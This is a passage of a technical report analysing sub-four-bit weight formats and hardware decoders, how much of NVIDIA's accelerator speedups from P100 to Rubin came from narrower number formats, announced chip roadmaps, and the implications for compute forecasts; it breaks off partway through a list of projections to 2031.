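CPTC is nearly as fast as INT4 on three of the four processors, because decoding the weights takes no longer than reading them from memory. The H100 has the fastest memory of the four, much faster than the L40S's, so decoding takes longer than reading. The H100 therefore has the most to gain from a built-in decoder. A simpler decoder with a 10-bit state reached 0.79 times the speed of INT4 on the H100.

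Without the circuit, using fewer bits can also bring no speedup. On Arm processors, two-bit CPTC ran as fast as INT4, and three-bit CPTC ran at 0.91 times that speed, although both read less data than INT4.

### Why codebooks can be slower than 16-bit weights

Other low-bit methods store groups of weights as entries in a codebook, and these can be even slower on current GPUs. Shan, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Vortex* that Llama-2-7B took 1.88 times as long with two-bit AQLM weights as with unrounded ones.

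One cause is that on-chip memory is divided into banks, and each bank can usually serve only one address at a time. Ordinary weights are stored in order, so software can spread the reads evenly over the banks, but codebook lookups go wherever the codes point, and requests for the same bank are served one after another. If 32 threads look up random entries in 32 banks, the busiest bank typically receives three or four requests, so the lookups take three or four times as long as they would without conflicts.

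Removing the conflicts alone isn't enough. Wang and colleagues, who had shown the same slowdown for codebook-compressed caches, simulated a chip whose vector unit looks up weights without conflicts but then writes the expanded weights back to on-chip memory. It was only a few percent faster than the same chip using 16-bit numbers. Trainium 4 avoids this extra memory traffic by decoding weights on their way into the matrix unit.

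Small lookup tables cause fewer problems than codebooks. A three-bit table has only eight entries, while a typical codebook has at least 256 entries of several numbers each. *Fast Matrix Multiplications for Lookup Table-Quantized LLMs* (2024) describes FLUTE, software that supports three-bit weights and stores several copies of the table so that threads don't have to wait to read it. With fewer than 32 tokens at a time, FLUTE can run 2 to 4 times as fast as existing programs.

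### Research designs for codebooks and trellis codes

*EVA* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids expanding the weights by first multiplying the activations by the codebook entries, then using the stored codes to look up the results. For example, two-bit weights can be stored in groups of eight, where each group is the sum of one entry from each of two 256-entry codebooks. For eight activations and 4,096 outputs, the ordinary method needs 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 multiplications, while EVA needs 2 × 256 × 8 = 4,096, followed by 8,192 lookups. EVA stores results for different groups of activations in different memory banks, so the lookups don't conflict.

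Duan and colleagues report a speed up to 11.17 times that of FIGLUT, an earlier accelerator based on lookup tables. The method works best when the chip serves only a few users at a time, because each token has different activations and needs its own table of results.

*Vortex*, largely by the same group at Duke University, describes a design that works like EVA when there are few tokens, and expands the weights and multiplies them normally when there are many. Shan and colleagues report that it decodes 8.03 times as fast as FIGLUT on average. Part of that speedup comes from skipping small activations, which speeds up even a two-bit model by a factor of 1.37, so the 8.03 figure overstates the benefit of the weight format.

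Wang and colleagues' own design, VQACC, needs less added hardware. It keeps the codebooks in the buffer that already holds the weights, so a lookup becomes an ordinary buffer read. The added circuits take up 0.17% of the matrix unit's area. The simulations covered 1 to 32 users, with one- or two-bit weights and two- or four-bit caches. On average, VQACC was 1.79 times as fast as the same chip with 16-bit numbers, 2.63 times as fast as EVA and 1.10 times as fast as Vortex.

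The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to the other two designs. EVA was the fastest for up to eight users and fell behind only in larger batches. Vortex can use a similar method for small batches, but Wang and colleagues left that mode out of their comparison.

A speedup of 1.79 is small for weights that take up 8 to 16 times less memory. One limit is how fast the simulated chip's matrix unit can load weights. It accepts 32 per cycle at one gigahertz, which is 64 gigabytes per second for 16-bit weights, while the memory supplies 25.6. Even if reading the weights from memory took no time, multiplying by them could be at most 2.5 times as fast, and six-bit weights would already reach that limit. Smaller caches helped even less with long contexts. At 32,000 tokens, a two-bit cache shortened the decode step by only about a quarter. Data-center chips have far faster memory and larger matrix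 units, so their limits will differ.

*XOR-TRELLIS*, by researchers at the chip designer Arm, decodes two-bit weights into FP4 instead of an eight-bit format. The decoder holds four lists of four FP4 values. Fourteen earlier bits select a list and can reorder it, and two new bits then select a value from it. For example, if the selected list is −3, −0.5, 1 and 4 and the new bits are 01, the decoder returns the second value, −0.5, when there is no reordering. If the earlier bits include 10 as the reordering bits, the decoder combines 10 with 01 by exclusive-or to get 11, which selects the fourth value, 4.

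Que and colleagues estimate that the logic before the final table lookup needs only about 14 two-input exclusive-or gates. With four-bit activations, the FP4 multipliers on current chips could use the decoded weights at full speed, so a model would store its weights in two bits and still use four-bit arithmetic. On Gaussian data, though, limiting the output to FP4 values leaves fewer choices than CPTC's 127 eight-bit values.

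All four designs are research proposals, and their speedups are for different simulated chips and relative to different baselines. Speedups over FIGLUT or 16-bit hardware are little help in estimating how much faster these designs would be than a chip with native FP4.

### Better four-bit models or smaller ones

Amazon presents Trainium 4's decoder mainly as a way to improve four-bit models. The company's announcement, by Diamant, has the phrase "the full value of 4-bit AI" in its title, and Balın's main result is that CPTC comes within 0.07 bits of the ideal at four bits. Four-bit use is also safer for customers, because accuracy improves while the weights take slightly less memory than in NVFP4.

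But the chip could have improved four-bit weights without also supporting one, two and three bits. Amazon's engineers gave each width its own data type in the instruction that loads weights, so a customer could try three-bit weights without waiting for a new chip and keep sensitive layers at four bits or more. NVIDIA's three-bit operand is probably meant to save memory rather than improve quality, since a table of eight values is less accurate than FP4 on Gaussian weights. However, NVIDIA's software still focuses on formats of four bits or more.

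Some companies already serve small models with weights below four bits. Taalas built a chip for three- and six-bit weights, and Together AI hosts a ternary model with 27 billion parameters. No company appears to have announced a service that runs a large model with three-bit or two-bit weights on Rubin or Trainium 4.

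## How much of past and announced chip speedups came from narrower formats

From the P100 in 2016 to Rubin in 2026, the peak throughput of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs rose about 1,650-fold. Narrower formats contributed a factor of four to nine, depending on the counting method. The rest came from matrix units, more and smaller transistors, a second die and much more power.

### NVIDIA's chips from P100 to Rubin

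The table gives peaks in PFLOPS, without sparsity. "Dies" counts only the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic.

| Chip | Narrowest format in common use | Peak in that format | Peak in 16 bits | Dies | Power | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | FP16 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 1 | 300 W | 0.73 TB/s |
| V100 (2017) | FP16 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 | 300 W | 0.9 TB/s |
| A100 (2020) | INT8 | 0.624 | 0.312 | 1 | 400 W | 2.0 TB/s |
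| H100 (2022) | FP8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 700 W | 3.35 TB/s |
| B200 (2024) | FP4 | 10 | 2.5 | 2 | 1,200 W | 8 TB/s |
| B300 (2025) | FP4 | 15 | 2.5 | 2 | 1,400 W | 8 TB/s |
| Rubin (2026) | FP4 | 35 | 4 | 2 | about 2,500 W | 19.2 TB/s |

The P100 and V100 peaks come from *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally. Most of the later figures come from NVIDIA's comparison of its Hopper and Blackwell chips and from its specifications for Rubin. Rubin's power is an upper estimate because it includes each GPU's share of the power for processors, networking and cooling. NVIDIA fits 40,000 of these GPUs into a 100-megawatt data center, which allows 2,500 watts for each.

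The gain at 16 bits shows roughly what everything except the format contributed. Dividing the total gain by it leaves the format's part:

| Step | Total gain | Gain at 16 bits | Left for the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 1 |
| V100 to A100 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| A100 to H100 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1 |
| H100 to B200 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| B200 to B300 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| B300 to Rubin | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
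| P100 to Rubin | 1,650 | 189 | 8.8 |

The largest step, from the P100 to the V100, came from NVIDIA's first matrix units, which multiply small matrices with one instruction, rather than from a narrower format. Only two steps brought a narrower format into common use, and each format doubled peak speed. The fivefold gain from the H100 to the B200 is the product of 2 from the format, 2 from the second die and 1.25 from everything else.

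Halving the bit width from 16 to 8 and again to 4 doubles throughput each time, which accounts for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 2.2 came after Blackwell introduced FP4, because NVIDIA then increased FP4 throughput faster than 16-bit throughput.

Narrower formats account for more of the speedup in recent years. Rubin's peak throughput is 17.5 times the H100's, but at 16 bits it is only 4 times as high. Formats also account for a larger share of the gain in throughput per watt than of the gain in total throughput. From the V100 to the B200, peak throughput rose 80-fold and power rose fourfold, so throughput per watt rose 20-fold. Narrower formats contributed a factor of 4 to that gain and all other improvements a factor of 5, so the two have been almost equally valuable where electricity limits a data center.

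How much of the speedup came from the narrower format depends on which wider format is the baseline. From the B300 to Rubin, FP8 throughput rose 3.5-fold and FP4 throughput only 2.3-fold, so with an 8-bit baseline the format's contribution would be negative. 16-bit throughput rose 1.6-fold, matching the growth in transistors from 208 billion to 336 billion (the Rubin count is from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*). That suggests NVIDIA let 16-bit arithmetic grow with the chip and put extra effort into 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, though clock speeds and circuit design also changed.

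The share of the speedup credited to narrower formats also depends on which formats are counted. The A100 had a four-bit integer mode (and a one-bit mode) that few customers used, with a peak of 1.25 quadrillion operations per second. The B200 is eight times as fast as the A100 at four bits, the same ratio as at 16 bits, so by this measure narrower formats contributed nothing to the speedup between the two chips. Blackwell did add a four-bit format accurate enough for language models.

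From the P100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth rose 26-fold, while peak arithmetic throughput rose 1,650-fold. Because an NVFP4 weight takes 4.5 bits instead of 16, the number of weights the memory can deliver per second rose 93-fold. For decode, which is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the 93-fold rise is a better measure of progress than the rise in peak throughput.

### Why headline gains are larger

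NVIDIA advertises Blackwell Ultra, the design of the B300, as 7.5 times as fast as the H100. This figure compares 15 PFLOPS in FP4 with 2 PFLOPS in FP8. When both chips use FP8, the newer one is 2.5 times as fast, but it has two dies and uses twice the power. Its FP8 speed per die or per watt is only 1.25 times that of the H100.

A customer who runs a model in FP8 and can move it to FP4 benefits from both the new chip and the narrower format. But the gain from the format happens only once, because the next chip can't repeat it by offering FP4 again.

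Sparsity, which assumes that half of the weights are zero, inflates other comparisons. For Rubin, NVIDIA gives 50 PFLOPS for inference with sparsity and 35 for training without it, both in NVFP4. Tom's Hardware repeats NVIDIA's claim that 50 PFLOPS is five times Blackwell's figure, but the Blackwell figure is the B200's 10 PFLOPS without sparsity. The gain is 3.5-fold if neither figure counts sparsity and 2.5-fold if both do. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* likewise compares Rubin's 50 with 10 for the B200 and 15 for the B300.

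Sparsity isn't a fixed multiplier either. It doubles the B200's FP4 peak, but adds only a third on the B300 and 43% on Rubin.

With these choices, the gain from the H100 to Rubin can be almost anything:

| Comparison | Rubin | H100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits on both | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| FP8 on both | 17.5 | 2 | 8.75 |
| FP4 against FP8 | 35 | 2 | 17.5 |
| FP4 with sparsity against FP8 without | 50 | 2 | 25 |

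### Dally's thousandfold gain

Dally's 2023 talk gives the best-known account of where the speed came from. His chart starts with the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, and ends with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. He divided the thousandfold gain into four factors:

- Number formats contributed 16 times, as chips went from 32-bit floating point to 8 bits.
- Complex instructions contributed 12.5 times.
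- Process technology, meaning smaller and more efficient transistors, contributed 2.5 times.
- Sparsity contributed 2 times.

The factors multiply to 1,000, which roughly matches the 1,015-fold gain between the chart's endpoints. However, the chart compares 32-bit arithmetic without sparsity on the old chip with 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity on the new one. Without sparsity, the gain is about 508-fold.

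Complex instructions help because every instruction uses a fixed amount of energy on overhead. By Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its operands takes about 30 picojoules, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules that a simple 16-bit multiply-and-add takes. A matrix instruction has a similar overhead but uses over a hundred picojoules for arithmetic, so the overhead is only around a fifth of the arithmetic energy.

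Dally's factor of 16 for number formats is harder to accept. On NVIDIA's chips, halving the width of numbers has usually doubled throughput, so going from 32 to 8 bits would give a factor of 4. His 16 is close to the reduction in multiplier energy. In his table, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one 0.2, a ratio of 15.5. The Next Platform attributed a factor of 4 in the same gain to precision and 100 to instructions and other design changes, including sparsity.

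Counting transistors gives a third split. The K20X had about 7 billion and the H100 has 80 billion, about 11 times as many. If formats and sparsity contributed factors of 4 and 2, about 11 is left for instructions, close to Dally's 12.5. This split moves most of the credit taken from formats to process technology and larger dies. More multipliers fit on a chip both because each is simpler and because transistors are smaller, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. A range of 4 to 16 for formats is reasonable. According to StatNano (2023), Dally called number representation the biggest gain, but at a factor of 4 it would be smaller than the gains from transistors and instructions.

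*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, November 2024) extended the chart to the B200, for a gain of 5,000 times in twelve years. It raised the format factor from 16 to 32 for the step to FP4, raised the process technology factor from 2.5 to 3, and added a factor of 2 for the larger die area. The factors now multiply to 4,800. The step from 8 to 4 bits counts as a doubling, whereas each of the two halvings from 32 to 8 bits counted as a factor of four. If the multiplier's area or energy use had determined speed throughout, the total for formats would have been 64.

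### What Dally expected next

Dally's 2023 list of future directions included narrower number formats, more efficient arithmetic, more sparsity, and less energy for moving data. One of his proposals, a separate scale for each group of 16 to 64 values, resembles NVFP4, the format NVIDIA put into Blackwell a year later.

Dally also proposed logarithmic numbers, which store only the exponent of a value. To multiply 8 by 4, a chip adds the exponents 3 and 2 and gets 5, the exponent of 32. With four bits, his format has a worst-case rounding error of 9%, compared with 13% for a similar floating-point format and 33% for integers. Addition is harder because the chip first has to convert the numbers back from logarithmic form. NVIDIA lists no logarithmic format for any of its chips through Rubin.

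A small test chip supported his optimism. It used four-bit integers with a scale per group and reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times the H100's efficiency. But it reached that figure at its lowest voltage, where it presumably ran at around a tenth of its top speed, and with half of the inputs at zero. The chip performed twice as many operations per cycle in 4 bits as in 8, so the bit width explains only part of the tenfold difference.

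By 2024 Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, expected about another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from sparsity, number representation and data movement together, compared with the 1,250-fold gain he estimated for the past. If the three contributed equally, each would bring a factor of about 2.2. He thus expected far less from number formats than the factor of 32 he said they had already brought. He expected a larger gain, between 10 and 100 times, from better and more specialized models.

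### How much of the chip each format gets

According to NVIDIA, FP4 runs three times as fast as FP8 on the B300, although FP4 numbers are half as wide. On the B200, FP4 runs twice as fast. Both chips have 208 billion transistors and use the same manufacturing process, so the difference comes from NVIDIA's design choices.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports that NVIDIA gave up throughput in some other formats for Blackwell Ultra's speedup. Peak 8-bit integer throughput fell from 4.5 quadrillion operations per second to 0.3, and 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, also slowed. The power limit rose by 200 watts. FP8 throughput did not change.

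The speed gap between formats of the same width is even larger on Rubin. Wccftech lists 0.25 quadrillion operations per second for 8-bit integers, while NVIDIA gives 17.5 quadrillion for FP8, which is 70 times as fast. Language models use FP8 far more, so NVIDIA devotes more transistors to it.

A narrower format doesn't always increase speed. Rubin and AMD's MI455X both run six-bit floating-point numbers at the same rate as FP8, so a six-bit format saves memory on these chips but doesn't make multiplication faster. Three-bit multiplication could likewise be no faster than four-bit on a chip built around four-bit units, since three bits, like six, is not half the width of the next wider format.

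The circuits still limit the choice of speedup. Halving the width of both numbers in a multiplication lets the same wires carry twice as many values and cuts the multiplier's work to a quarter. The B300's threefold speedup falls between the twofold and fourfold gains these would suggest. Any speedup above twofold takes up more of the chip.

Past speed ratios between formats reflect what chipmakers thought customers wanted as well as what the circuits allowed. The speed of a future two-bit format relative to FP4 would also depend on how much chip area the designer gave it. A chipmaker could make that ratio large by slowing down other formats if it expected most customers to use two bits, but if it expected few users, it would probably add a two-bit mode with little or no extra speed, or leave the mode out.

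### What the announced chips promise

All the large makers of data-center accelerators either offer four-bit arithmetic or will soon. After that, they plan to get further speedups from other sources.

| Chip | Expected | Narrowest arithmetic format announced | Main source of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra | 2027 or 2028 | FP4 | Up to twice as many dies |
| NVIDIA Feynman | 2028 | FP4 | Stacked dies, a newer process, custom memory |
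| AMD MI455X | Launched July 2026 | FP4 | A newer process, faster memory |
| AMD MI500 series | 2027 | FP4 | A newer process, more bandwidth |
| Google TPU 8 | 2026 | FP4 | First native FP4 in a TPU |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 2026 | FP4 | A newer process, native FP4 |
| Amazon Trainium 4 | 2027 | FP4 | Faster FP4, more bandwidth |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | 2027 | FP4 | Larger dies or more of them |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028 | FP4 | Larger dies or more of them |

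NVIDIA planned to give Rubin Ultra four compute dies of about 800 square millimetres each, instead of Rubin's two, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* reported an original target of 100 PFLOPS in FP4, twice Rubin's figure with sparsity, so speed would have doubled along with the amount of silicon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, now expects between one and two times Rubin's FP4 throughput, with a central estimate of 38 PFLOPS. It also notes reports that the denser Rubin Ultra racks have slipped to 2028.

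NVIDIA plans to stack GPU dies on top of each other in Feynman, according to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM*. Epoch AI expects Feynman to use a 1.6-nanometre process, compared with 3 nanometres for Rubin. NVIDIA has announced no new number format for Feynman. It is still adding its four-bit format, NVFP4, to its Groq inference processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs*.

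**AMD.** AMD lists the MI455X at 40.3 PFLOPS in MXFP4, 20.1 in FP8 and 5 in FP16, and announced a memory bandwidth of 23.3 terabytes per second at the launch (AMD, 2026). For the MI500 series, AMD promises up to 1,000 times the AI performance of the MI300X from 2023, but Tom's Hardware notes that it hasn't defined the measure exactly. An AMD chart from July 2026 uses tokens per second per GPU, according to TechFinitive. Such a figure can include better software, larger systems and the step from FP8 to FP4. The measure can't be peak throughput, because a thousand times the MI300X's 2.6 PFLOPS in FP8 would be 65 times the MI455X's FP4 peak. ServeTheHome names more bandwidth as the main new feature.

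Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, stopped at FP8, and the eighth generation added FP4. Microsoft's Maia 200 does a little over 10 PFLOPS in FP4 and half as much in FP8. For both companies, part of the current generation's speedup comes from doubling throughput by moving from 8 to 4 bits, and the next generation can't gain from that step again.

When Amazon announced Trainium 4 in December 2025, it aimed for at least six times Trainium 3's FP4 throughput and three times its FP8 throughput. Trainium 3 expands four-bit numbers to eight bits before multiplying, so it multiplies them no faster than FP8. The sixfold target therefore combines a threefold speedup at a fixed format with a doubling from multiplying four-bit numbers directly. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the chip has exceeded its performance goals.

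The same announcement also describes a large speedup from memory. Trainium3SR pairs Trainium 3 with a second chip full of fast on-chip memory, which handles decode. Amazon's model Ergo produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium 3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair.

**Huawei.** The Ascend 950 supports MXFP4 (Huawei, 2026). The Ascend 960 will add HiF4, Huawei's own four-bit format, which the company says is more precise than other four-bit formats (The Digital Insider, 2025, *Huawei announces new Ascend chips, to power world's most powerful clusters*). Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists planned FP4 throughput of 2 PFLOPS for the 950, 4 for the 960 and 8 for the 970. FP8 throughput also doubles with each chip, from 1 to 2 to 4 PFLOPS, so narrower formats don't account for any of the planned speedup between these chips. Better transistors can't explain much of it either. Epoch AI expects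 the 970's process to be only 20% denser than the 950's, and concludes that Huawei must use larger dies, more dies in each package, or both.

Huawei updated the plan in September 2026. It now expects to release the 960DT, a version of the 960, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, according to 华侨网's *华为：昇腾960芯片研发超预期* (2026). The 970 and a new 980 are to follow in 2028 and 2029, each with another doubling. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*, reports that the 960PR's FP4 performance is twice what Huawei had planned, or about 8 PFLOPS. Huawei's 4,096-chip system totals 16,000 FP4 PFLOPS, or 3.9 per chip, so it probably uses the 960DT at the speed first planned.

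None of these six companies appears to have announced native arithmetic below four bits for a data-center chip. Rubin's three-bit table operand and Trainium 4's decoder are not exceptions, because both expand their codes before multiplying. The lack of announcements is fairly strong evidence that chips due by 2027 will not have such arithmetic, since their designs are finished or nearly so. It is weaker evidence for Feynman and the Ascend 970. NVIDIA presented FP4 only in March 2024, the year Blackwell began to ship, and a company planning a two-bit or three-bit format for 2028 would have little reason to reveal it now.

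## Forecasting accelerator performance when formats stop narrowing

Anyone projecting accelerator speed has to decide how to treat narrower number formats, a source of growth that may have ended. The simplest way is to keep it separate from the rest. If chips get faster by a factor of $g$ each year within a fixed format, and design changes add one-time steps $s_1, s_2, \dots$, then performance after $t$ years is

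$$P(t) = P_0 \times g^t \times s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots.$$

The growth factor compounds, but each step counts only once.

In Dally's account, NVIDIA's chips improved a thousandfold in ten years, or 2.0 times a year. Dally credited number formats with a factor of 16. Without that factor, the gain is 62.5-fold, or 1.5 times a year. At that rate, a further one-time doubling from narrower numbers would equal about 1.7 years of growth. Over the next ten years, growth of 2.0 times a year would give another thousandfold gain, while growth of 1.5 times a year plus that doubling would give a 125-fold gain.

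The result depends on how much formats contributed and what else counts as a one-time step. If formats contributed only a factor of 4, performance still grows by a factor of 1.7 a year without them. If they contributed 16 and sparsity's factor of 2 is also a one-time step, the remaining growth is a factor of 1.4 a year. Also removing Dally's factor of 12.5 for complex instructions leaves growth of less than 10% a year. That probably excludes too much, since the number of transistors on NVIDIA's chips grew by about 27% a year over the same period.

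### Trends within a format and across formats

Epoch AI has the most useful data on growth within a single number format. It finds that the performance of machine-learning chips, measured in 16-bit operations, has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Matrix units and narrower formats added further gains.

The choice of what to count changes the growth rate enormously, even for the same two chips. The P100 came out in April 2016 and the B300 in August 2025:

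| What is counted | Gain from P100 to B300 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations | about 7 | 24% |
| 16-bit operations | about 120 | 66% |
| Operations times bit width | about 200 | 76% |
| Operations in the narrowest common format | about 710 | 101% |

The 66% in the second row includes the gain from matrix units, which made the V100 almost six times as fast as the P100. Without that gain, 16-bit growth between the chips in that row is 38% a year, close to Epoch AI's figure.

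The third row uses the unit in which Epoch AI tracks performance per dollar. This unit is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit width, so a format half as wide and twice as fast scores the same as the old one. FP4 on the B300 is three times as fast as FP8, so it scores 1.5 times as high. By this measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

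A two-bit mode twice as fast as FP4 would not change either of these trends. A count of 16-bit operations would exclude it, and in the width-weighted count its halved width would cancel out its doubled speed.

Projections of total compute also depend on which number format they count in. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast from 2025, uses BF16. In it, the largest training systems grow 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55 times a year, with speed per chip rising about eightfold (from 0.3 to 2.5 PFLOPS) and the number of chips about nineteenfold. It predicts slower growth after 2028 and doesn't count gains from narrower formats, though it notes that a run in FP8 could do about twice as many operations.

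*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, instead converts processing performance into H100 equivalents. This unit is convenient but ambiguous. A B300 equals 2.5 H100s at 16 bits, 3.75 if each operation is weighted by its bit width, and 7.5 if its FP4 peak is compared with the H100's FP8 peak. A forecaster who switched conversions partway through a series would create an artificial jump in performance.

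No published projection appears to include an explicit gain from arithmetic below four bits. If formats stop narrowing, forecasts measured in 16-bit operations therefore need no correction, but forecasts that extend NVIDIA's headline peaks do.

### How older forecasts have held up

Peak performance within a given format has grown at a fairly stable rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) put it at one doubling every 2.3 years, based on 47 accelerators. At that rate, 16-bit performance would have grown 3.4-fold from the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, and it actually grew 4-fold. Peak performance in each chip's narrowest format grew 17.5-fold over the same period, so a forecast of advertised speeds based on the 16-bit trend would have been too low by a factor of five.

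The same report found that memory bandwidth doubled only every four years. NVIDIA's best chips have since improved much faster, and Rubin has almost six times the bandwidth of the H100 from four years earlier. The rates differ partly because the report's trend covered many kinds of chip, while this comparison includes only the most expensive ones.

Epoch AI's earlier study, *Trends in GPU price performance*, counted 32-bit operations and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 to 2.95 years, depending on the group of GPUs. One of its authors later called 32-bit arithmetic the wrong thing to measure for machine learning, because it leaves out matrix units and narrower formats. The team knew this at the time, but the author thought the study should have stressed it more. The author had come away believing that most growth in compute came from spending, but later concluded that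 effective compute was probably growing faster than Moore's law.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* presented another early model, which used data on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and explained nearly all of their progress with two variables, transistor size and the number of cores. Assuming that transistors cannot shrink much below the size of a silicon atom, it predicted that progress would stop between about 2027 and 2035. It is too early to judge that prediction, but the 32-bit speed of NVIDIA's data-center chips has already nearly stalled, rising only from 67 trillion operations per second on the H100 to 80 trillion on Blackwell Ultra. It stalled because NVIDIA gave the chip area to other formats, not because of the atomic limit.

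### Dettmers's case that the one-time gains are used up

In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features a designer can add only once: 16-bit numbers, matrix units, high-bandwidth memory, hardware for moving blocks of data, then 8-bit and finally 4-bit numbers. In his view, any further change to number formats only trades memory use against arithmetic speed. He expects rack-level improvements to run out in 2026 or 2027, which would leave few sources of further gains beyond better memory and packaging.

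His underlying reason is that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to travel, and a larger memory is on average farther from the circuits that use it. He writes that a chip with 10 exaflops (10,000 PFLOPS) would be easy to build, but that its memory could not supply data fast enough.

The dates don't quite fit, since the P100 had 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and the V100 had matrix units in 2017. Epoch AI's prices also count against a peak in 2018. Per dollar, the GB300 delivers about 3.6 times the width-weighted performance of the A100 from 2020. Without the factor of 1.5 from its extra FP4 speed, the gain is 2.4 times, or about 18% a year. That is much slower than the headline peak speeds suggest, so Dettmers is more accurate about price than about speed.

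Dan Fu of Together AI replied within days that existing chips are badly underused. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs reach only about 20% of peak arithmetic speed, and inference often stays below 10%. Fu also pointed out that current models had been trained on older hardware, and he counted four-bit training among the gains still to come. He and Dettmers continued the argument on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers stressed data movement and Fu stressed the performance that software leaves unused.

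Fu's utilization figures are on the low side. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* (Shafiq and Biewer, 2026) gives 35–50% for well-optimized work and 10–20% for the rest. Raising utilization from 20% to 40% would double a chip's output, but that too can happen only once or twice. Low utilization also weakens the case for narrower arithmetic, because it means something other than the multipliers is limiting the job's speed.

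Chipmakers have other ways to improve their products:

- Larger packages and racks raise the speed of each unit sold. They help much less per dollar, because twice the silicon costs roughly twice as much to make.
- Memory bandwidth rose 2.4-fold from the B300 to Rubin, slightly more than FP4 throughput.
- Separate chips for prefill and decode let each type avoid hardware it would hardly use. Shafiq and Biewer mention NVIDIA's Rubin CPX platform, which splits the two phases, and Groq's processor, whose on-chip memory moves 150 terabytes per second. Amazon's Trainium3SR splits the phases too.
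- Compressed storage reduces the data that has to travel, which is the very cost Dettmers emphasizes.

Most of these are also one-time steps, which supports his description of how progress works but not his conclusion that it is over. Rubin reached 3.5 times the B300's FP8 throughput in the generation after FP4 arrived, without a narrower format, although it also uses more power. Designers have kept finding new steps, so a forecast that includes only the known ones will tend to be too low.

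### Training still has a step left

Many models already run with four-bit weights, but most training still uses eight bits or more. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that FP16 and BF16 each reached half of new models by about the third year and became the default within five years. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it would be the standard for training around 2028, with four bits perhaps following later. Epoch AI could identify the training format for only 272 of 837 notable models, and developers of recent closed models often don't disclose it, so the largest laboratories may be ahead of this schedule, as NVIDIA was with Nemotron 3 Ultra.

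On Rubin, moving training from FP8 to FP4 doubles peak throughput. The real gain will be smaller, as with Inkling 2 Small, where tripling the peak made training only 8% faster. The gain also depends on the choice of format. In the comparison Huang and colleagues cite, MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens, which would reduce a doubling in speed to a net speedup of at most 2 / 1.36 = 1.47.

Because developers adopt a format gradually, the step will look like ordinary growth while it lasts. A doubling spread evenly over five years adds about 15% a year. Compounded with 36% growth within a format, it would produce a trend of 56% a year. A forecaster who extended that trend past the end of the transition would repeat the mistake in the thousandfold example.

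Inference has less left, but models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 would still need four-bit activations to use FP4 multipliers fully.

### Peak throughput and cost per token

Customers pay for tokens, and the cost of a token can change very differently from peak throughput. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index for Epoch AI that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Capacity counted in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold.

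Software and better models reduce costs faster than narrower formats do. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the low end of that range, the price halves in less than four months, which is about the same saving as a narrower format that doubles accelerator performance.

Profit margins can also affect performance per dollar more than a number format does. In Epoch AI's price data, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much width-weighted performance per dollar as the GB300. Epoch AI counts only what Google pays to have its chips made, whereas NVIDIA's prices include NVIDIA's margin. A customer renting a TPU would not get the full benefit of this difference, but competition that reduced margins could lower the cost of a token as much as another halving of the bit width.

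Electricity also limits many data centers. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, finds that energy efficiency doubles every two years. Where power is scarce, 40% a year is a better starting point for forecasts than growth in speed per chip, which comes partly from chips drawing more power.

### Three projections to 2031

The projections below start from Rubin in 2026, with 35 PFLOPS in FP4. Arithmetic and memory bandwidth both grow by 36% a year, or 4.7-fold in five years. For bandwidth this is close to NVIDIA's record of 38% a year since the P100. The scenarios differ only in what happens below four bits:

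1. Nothing is gained. Models stay at four bits in both memory and arithmetic.
2. Weights shrink once, from 4.5 to 2.5 storage bits, and chips widen them before multiplying.
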